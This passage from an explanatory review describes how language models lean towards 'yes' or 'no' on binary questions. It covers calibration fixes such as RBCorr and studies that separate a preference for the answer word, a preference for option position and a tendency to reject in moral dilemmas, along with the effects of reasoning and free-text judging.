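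For example, suppose the averages are −1.2 for "Yes" and −0.4 for "No". For a new question, the model gives −0.9 for "Yes" and −0.5 for "No", so it would normally answer "No". Subtracting the averages gives 0.3 for "Yes" and −0.1 for "No", so the answer becomes "Yes". The answer changes because the original value for "No" is only 0.4 higher than the value for "Yes" on this question, compared with 0.8 higher on average.

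Bhatt and Ivanova tested this on four balanced sets of yes-no questions. The questions covered sums, reading comprehension, the properties of things ("Does an iguana bask in the sun?") and everyday situations, such as whether someone who makes another person's job easier is helping. They found that a calibration set of 100 questions was generally enough. The table gives the accuracy before and after correction for two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which leaned towards "No" like the other models.

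| Questions | Without instruction training | With instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 74.2% → 86.6% | 78.8% → 84.6% |
| Reading comprehension | 59.0% → 87.9% | 86.6% → 88.7% |
| Properties of things | 79.0% → 87.0% | 86.3% → 86.3% |
| Everyday situations | 65.9% → 72.5% | 75.0% → 75.5% |

In all eight cases, the corrected model gave each answer between 48% and 52% of the time. The large gain on reading comprehension means the model without instruction training could tell most true claims from false ones but usually answered "No". That version was also the more biased of the two on every set, so chat training can't be the only source of the bias.

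Two older methods don't need questions with known answers. Contextual calibration replaces the question with something empty, such as "N/A", and treats the model's resulting preference as its bias. Batch calibration uses the model's average preference over a batch of real questions. On reading comprehension, for models without instruction training, contextual calibration raised accuracy by 11.8 points, batch calibration by 26.5 and RBCorr by 28.9. Batch calibration could introduce a bias if most of the correct answers in a batch were "no", because it would treat part of the model's correct preference as an error.

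RBCorr needs the model's log-probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide, and a new calibration set for each use. Bhatt and Ivanova tried reusing corrections and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the benefit. Across all their question types, including multiple choice, 22% of transfers to another dataset succeeded, as did 10% of those to another model or another prompt. A model therefore doesn't seem to have a fixed preference for "No" that one could measure once and subtract everywhere.

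Changing the prompt can move the criterion too. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI, and the prompt stated what percentage were. Raising the stated percentage from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, with sensitivity roughly unchanged. In the other 24, the model gave nearly the same answer to every text whatever the prompt said. Telling a model that half the claims are true might therefore reduce its excess "no" answers, but perhaps not when the bias is extreme.

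### What is left to correct on unknown questions

RBCorr moves the point at which a model switches from "no" to "yes", and on the tests above tuning did little more than that. Neither gives the model facts it lacks. Under the equal-variance model behind the formulas for $d'$ and $c$, moving this point can achieve an accuracy of at most $\Phi(d'/2)$ on a balanced test, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Mistral's original sensitivity, that maximum is about 73% on MuSiQue but only 51% on GSM8K.

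As a rough estimate from Song and colleagues' averages, an ideal shift would raise accuracy for absent items in the yes-no format from about 53% to 57% for Qwen, 54% to 56% for Llama and 59% to 60% for GPT-4o. Supplying the relevant text raised Qwen's accuracy much more, to about 74%.

An ideal shift would also be hard to find. GPT-4o has almost no bias on known items but a clear bias towards "no" on absent ones, so a shift based on a mixture of the two would be too strong for the known items and too weak for the absent ones. Choosing the right shift for a question would first require finding out whether the model has the knowledge to answer it.

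A shift can't always recover what a model knows, either. On the TriviaQA questions that GPT-4o had called unanswerable, its yes-no answers have a sensitivity of about 1.1, so a shift could raise their accuracy to at most 72%, well short of the 87% GPT-4o reached in the option format.

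## Answer word, option order and verdict in 2026 models

Researchers can also study the preference for "no" with moral questions, because the prompt can supply all the relevant facts. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and models the same dilemmas and found that rewording a question could reverse a model's advice.

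*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. The first compared 285 people from a representative US sample with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. It used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that "yes" was the equivalent answer.

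A bias toward inaction and a bias toward the word "no" produce the same answer when the question is whether to act, because "no" then means doing nothing. When "yes" means doing nothing, a bias toward inaction should lead a model to answer "yes", and a bias toward "no" should lead it to recommend acting. The second study, with 474 new participants, used reworded dilemmas and found both biases in the models again, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The third found the same with everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", so the result isn't limited to extreme cases.

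In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the bias. The version tuned for use as a chatbot strongly preferred "no". The version without this tuning didn't, and neither did Centaur, which researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that chat tuning probably introduced the bias. The Centaur result suggests that extra training alone doesn't have this effect.

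Bhatt and Ivanova found the opposite for Llama-3.1-8B on sums, reading comprehension and everyday knowledge, where the version without instruction training had the stronger preference for "No". Both results could be right, because chat tuning might weaken a preference for a particular word while also teaching a model not to endorse questionable conduct, and in a moral dilemma both options look questionable. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and a comparison within one model family can't show where the bias of a Claude or GPT model comes from.

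### Separating the three influences

A model that answers "no" to both wordings of a question may favour the word "no", favour the last option listed, or tend to reject whatever the question proposes. Small details of presentation can matter a lot. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were sensitive even to replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

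Huang varied these details separately. The study uses 20 dilemmas from earlier research, 19 of them word for word. Each dilemma pits an action that breaks a moral rule or harms someone for the greater good against one that keeps to the rule. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differ in how much the model reasons before it answers, and collected about 1.35 million replies. The main results cover only 18 of the dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

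In the first part of the test, the prompt asks "Do you APPROVE" of a course of action and ends "Answer ONLY with yes or no." A matching prompt changes only "APPROVE" to "OPPOSE". For each pair, the total bias is

$$b = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{approve}) + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{oppose}) - 1$$

A model scores 0 if the shares of the time it says it approves and says it opposes add up to 100%, such as 70% and 30%. It scores −1 if it always answers "no" and 1 if it always answers "yes".

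Huang also reversed the order to "no or yes". If $b_1$ is the result with "yes" first and $b_2$ the result with "no" first, then

$$b_{\text{word}} = \frac{b_1 + b_2}{2}, \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \frac{b_1 - b_2}{2}$$

Reversing the order of the options changes the sign of a preference for the first or last option but doesn't affect a preference for a word. The two preferences add up to $b_1$, the bias measured with the usual order.

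The word component still mixes a preference for the word "no" with a preference for rejecting, since "no" always expresses a rejection in these prompts. In the second part of the test, the model therefore answers with a letter, for example "A" for yes or "B" for no. Huang varied the verb, the meaning of the letters and the order of the options, which gives eight combinations. Averaging over all eight cancels out preferences for a letter or a position and leaves the preference for agreeing or rejecting, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

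The table shows what a model would do if it had only one of these preferences and no view about the dilemma.

| What the model favours | Reply to "yes or no" | Reply to "no or yes" | Letters, over all eight combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "no" | No | No | No preference |
| The last option | No | Yes | No preference |
| Rejecting the question's proposal | No | No | The letter that means "no" |

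This is a stricter version of Song and colleagues' labelled yes-no format, and it avoids the answer-order problem in Braun's "disagree" questions.

### Two contrasting models

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest total bias, −0.91, when it answered without thinking first. With "yes" listed first, it answered "no" about 95% of the time, whether it was asked if it approved or if it opposed. The word component was −0.70 and the position component −0.21, which implies that it still answered "no" about 75% of the time with "no" listed first.

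Sonnet 4.5 rejected nearly everything when it answered in words but showed no general tendency to reject when it answered with letters. With letters, its preference for a verdict was only +0.04, and the 95% interval included zero. This is strong evidence of a format-level bias in this model.

The figures are less reliable than the number of replies suggests. Huang included a question only if every version of it got a readable answer, which for Sonnet 4.5 left 736 of the 1,728 planned sets for the yes-no questions. The results with letters cover only 11 of the 18 dilemmas. If the model tended to give unreadable answers to particular dilemmas, leaving those out could have changed the averages.

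Letters also introduced a bias toward B. Sonnet 4.5 chose B about 70% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 without thinking chose it about 66% of the time. If the options were always "(A) Yes" and "(B) No", a preference for B would look the same as a preference for "no".

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna shows a different pattern. Without reasoning, its total bias on the yes-no questions was −0.08 and its word component −0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. But with letters it had a verdict attachment of +0.42, the largest in the study, meaning it chose the letter for "yes" about 71% of the time. Huang's figures imply that Luna agreed that it approved of a course of action in about 57% of replies and that it opposed the same course in about 85%. These shares add up to 142%, whereas consistent answers would add up to 100%. The preference for "yes" was nearly as strong when Luna answered with numerals (+0.38)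 or with plus and minus signs (+0.39).

Huang describes this as a bias that a balanced yes-no test can't detect. When Luna answered "yes" or "no", its answers were close to balanced. A pull towards the word "no" may have cancelled a pull towards agreeing, or Luna may have had no strong preference in the yes-no format and answering with a symbol produced one. The yes-no results fit both explanations.

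Most of the other models were biased in some way, though not in the same way:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 resembled Sonnet 4.5, with a total of −0.74 that came from both the word and its position.
- Claude Sonnet 5 had a small total bias towards "yes" (+0.07 without thinking), but a verdict attachment of +0.26.
- In the yes-no format, both Gemini models favoured the first option, while the Claude models with a sizeable position effect favoured the last.

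Every configuration had at least one component whose 95% interval excluded zero. With so many components, some intervals would exclude zero by chance, but 20 of the 23 configurations still had a component that passed a stricter correction and was at least 0.05 in size. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort.

### Another way to reverse the question

Neutrality doesn't easily explain Sonnet 4.5's answers. Someone neutral can truthfully answer "no" to both the "approve" and "oppose" questions, but a neutral model should also choose the letter that means "no" for both, and Sonnet 4.5 didn't.

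To check how much the choice of verbs mattered, Huang repeated the test on three models with entirely rewritten questions, as Cheung and colleagues had done. "Yes" now meant choosing the course for the greater good in one question and the course that follows the rule in the other. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 said "no" even more often, with totals of −0.94 and −0.96. Since the two questions cover both available courses, a model can't avoid choosing by answering "no" to both.

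On the rewritten questions, Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that includes zero, while its word component went from −0.03 to −0.29. The fall is too large to be ordinary variation between runs. When Huang gave Luna identical prompts again 3 to 14 days later, about one answer in seven changed, but its average stance moved by only 0.001.

Luna showed the largest hidden bias in the study when it answered "approve" and "oppose" questions with symbols, and it's unclear how far that bias extends beyond those questions. The separation between word and verdict was also less clear for the two Claude models in the rewritten test, where they now leaned towards the sign that meant rejection when they answered with plus and minus signs.

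### What reasoning changed

Reasoning reduced the largest biases. With an 8,000-token thinking budget, Sonnet 4.5's total moved 0.70 closer to zero and Haiku 4.5's moved 0.31 closer. Opus 5's moved 0.28 closer at maximum effort. On Song and colleagues' factual questions, by contrast, written reasoning made GPT-4o and Mistral answer "no" more often. The models, the type of reasoning and the questions all differ, so it is unclear which explains the different results.

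Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with numerals, symbols and words from other languages, and found that Sonnet 4.5's bias depended partly on how closely the labels resembled ordinary answers, with a stronger preference among those that did. The difference between real words and arbitrary labels was 0.38 without thinking and about zero with it.

But reasoning didn't remove every component. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the preference for the last option from −0.13 to −0.02 but had no detectable effect on the preference for the word. Huang collected the maximum-reasoning replies about two weeks after the others, so a change in the hosted model may have contributed. The software also failed to read about a third of the yes-no replies at this setting because of their formatting, although including them led to the same conclusion.

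For two of OpenAI's models, the total bias was a poor guide to what was happening.

| Model | Measure | No reasoning | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Total, yes-no format | +0.01 | +0.19 | +0.11 |
| | Verdict attachment, letters | +0.22 | +0.32 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Total, yes-no format | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| | Verdict attachment, letters | +0.42 | +0.32 | +0.22 |

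Reasoning cut Luna's verdict attachment by almost half, but its total barely changed. GPT-5.4-mini became more biased with a little reasoning and then less biased with more, so the direction of the effect depends on the amount of reasoning.

The name of a setting doesn't show how much a model reasoned. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning in 96.5% of replies, Sonnet 5 in 99.1% and Luna in 60.5%. In another configuration, Sonnet 4.6 could use up to 8,000 tokens for reasoning, but it used a median of seven. A comparison between "thinking off" and "thinking on" may therefore involve almost no difference in reasoning.

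### Why close decisions show the bias

The same preference for "no" can change some answers but not others. To describe this, Huang first measured each model's stance without asking for a binary answer. The models rated the acceptability of each of the two courses of action on a numerical scale, under 24 combinations of scale, wording and course. The stance, $\theta$, is the average rating of the course for the greater good minus that of the other course, and ranges from −1 to 1.

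The formula that links this stance to the binary answers is

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

For the answer word, $p_+$ is the probability that the model chooses the course for the greater good when "yes" means choosing it, and $p_-$ is the probability when "no" means choosing it. The parameter $m$ is the strength of the preference for "yes", in the same units as the stance, and a negative $m$ is a preference for "no". The other parameter, $s$, controls how sharply the answer depends on the stance. When $s$ is very small, a model that only slightly favours one course chooses it nearly every time.

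Suppose $m$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.3. If the model is undecided ($\theta = 0$), it chooses the course for the greater good 66% of the time under one wording and 34% under the other, a difference of 0.32. If it strongly favours that course ($\theta = 0.9$), the figures are 98% and 91%, a difference of 0.06. The preference for the word is equally strong in both cases, but it rarely changes the answer when the model strongly favours one course.

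A small average bias can therefore mean that a model has little preference for either word, or that the dilemmas were too easy to reveal one. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three of the 18 dilemmas. Its average bias was near zero, but the fitted curves suggest that it prefers both "no" and the first option, which would partly cancel in an ordinary "yes or no" prompt. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18, and its fitted preference for a word was only −0.03. This is better evidence that it favours neither word, though the uncertainty is fairly wide and its answers with letters leaned towards agreement.

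Huang tested the formula by using Haiku 4.5's results on the original dilemmas to predict its average bias on ten new ones. The formula predicted −0.44 for the word and −0.37 for position, close to the actual −0.49 and −0.32. But a much simpler method, assuming that the averages would stay the same, was more accurate for position (an error of 0.014, against 0.055 for the formula), though less accurate for the word (0.085 against 0.048). The formula predicted individual dilemmas poorly, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. It is a reasonable description of why bias is concentrated around close decisions, but it isn't yet a dependable way to predict a particular answer.

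### Is moral indecision like missing knowledge?

The formula works much like the earlier example, in which a constant bias of 0.1 in a model's raw scores matters only when the scores are close. A model may score "Yes" and "No" almost equally both on a moral dilemma with $\theta$ near zero and on a factual question it can't answer, so both kinds of question could reveal the same preference.

But a model can be undecided about a dilemma even when it isn't missing any information. It has read the story, and the considerations on each side may be of similar weight. Adding a text with more facts wouldn't necessarily help, whereas it greatly improved accuracy on Song and colleagues' absent items. A model can also rate two courses equally without any internal sign that it lacks knowledge. The base-rate and lack-of-knowledge arguments for answering "no" to a factual question don't apply either, since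 a dilemma leaves only two possible courses.

Dilemmas also have no answer key, and rating both courses equally may be the right response to a hard one. The mistake is giving incompatible answers to two versions of the same question. On a factual test, by contrast, a model can be consistent and still be wrong about every claim.

Huang's study therefore doesn't show that missing knowledge makes models say "no", but it suggests a way to test whether it does. Researchers could have a model rate the probability that a factual claim is true, ask it for yes-no answers in opposite wordings, and fit the same kind of curve separately to known and absent items. If $m$ were the same in both groups, missing knowledge would only be exposing a constant preference. If $m$ were further towards "no" on absent items, missing knowledge would be adding to that preference. The ratings might also be biased, so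 the test would work only if they stayed stable under different wordings, as Huang's mostly did.

### "Yes" on some tasks and "no" on others

The direction of the bias also varies outside moral dilemmas. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, some models leaned towards "yes" and others towards "no". Of the 29 models that answered the benchmark's 14,320 questions, 20 did no better than chance on their weaker answer.

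The benchmark also asks each question in a negated form. "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?" ask about the same thing, but the second can sound like an invitation to agree. Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning. As with Huang's rewritten dilemmas, a test's result may depend on how it reverses the question.

Medical questions can produce a preference for "yes". *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (2025) reports that many models lean towards "yes" or "maybe" on a Swedish version of PubMedQA. A disproportionate number of the questions in this version have the answer "yes", so the bias raises scores. Newer models tend to have a weaker preference for "yes" and score lower as a result. PubMedQA was a similar exception in Song and colleagues' results.

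Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, found a bias in the other direction. They asked models to simulate human responses to value statements and to judge the sentiment of texts. The models gave more negative judgements when they had to choose a binary answer than when they used a continuous scale. The format therefore affects the answer, but the study compared the two formats with each other rather than with correct answers, so the continuous ratings might be too positive. Judging a text's sentiment as negative is also different from rejecting a claim.

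Two other studies from 2025 suggest that there is little agreement about which word models prefer. Huang reports that Du and colleagues examined a slight preference for "yes" over "no" as an exploitable weakness in *Investigating the Security Threat Arising from "Yes-No" Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*. Zhang and colleagues studied the effects of framing on several tasks in *Yes is Harder than No*, whose title suggests the opposite preference. A general claim that language models prefer one of these words should specify at least the model, the task and the wording.

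### Letting the model answer in its own words

If the answer format causes the bias, one remedy is to remove the format. Huang asked the models to describe the single course of action they would take and told them not to answer with yes, no or a letter. A second model classified each reply as choosing the greater good, following the rule, or making no clear commitment.

This seems to work well on moral dilemmas. Huang collected 23,035 free-text replies from 21 of the 23 configurations, and two judge models both found a clear choice in 97.5% of them. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the model had made a clear choice, not which choice it had made.

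A judge model can be biased toward a word or a position, so Huang also changed the order and labels of the judge's options. Neither change reversed any judgement, in 2,257 comparisons for order and 1,123 for labels. The second judge is a useful check, although Huang doesn't regard it as a fully independent replication.

High agreement between judges shows that the replies were easy to classify, but not that they were unbiased. The numerical ratings provide stronger support because they used a different format. For the typical configuration, free-text choices correlated at 0.87 with those ratings across dilemmas. Combining answers to the "approve" and "oppose" versions of each question did equally well, because a preference for "yes" or "no" shifts them in opposite directions and cancels out. Someone who can't use a second model could therefore ask both versions and treat conflicting answers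 as a sign that the model being tested is undecided.

Free text may not work as well for factual questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Huang's prompt said "You must decide", and the story supplied two courses of action to choose from. A model asked whether Matt Cohen attended the University of Toronto might reply that it has no information that he did. If the judge recorded this as a denial, the judge would be introducing an unfounded "no". The judge would need a separate category for such replies, but even in the moral study, the hardest judgement was whether a reply had made a choice at all. Huang reviewed 120 difficult cases without seeing the judges' labels and almost always agreed with them about which course a reply had chosen. Huang agreed with one judge 88% of the time, and with the other only 78%, about whether the reply had chosen one.
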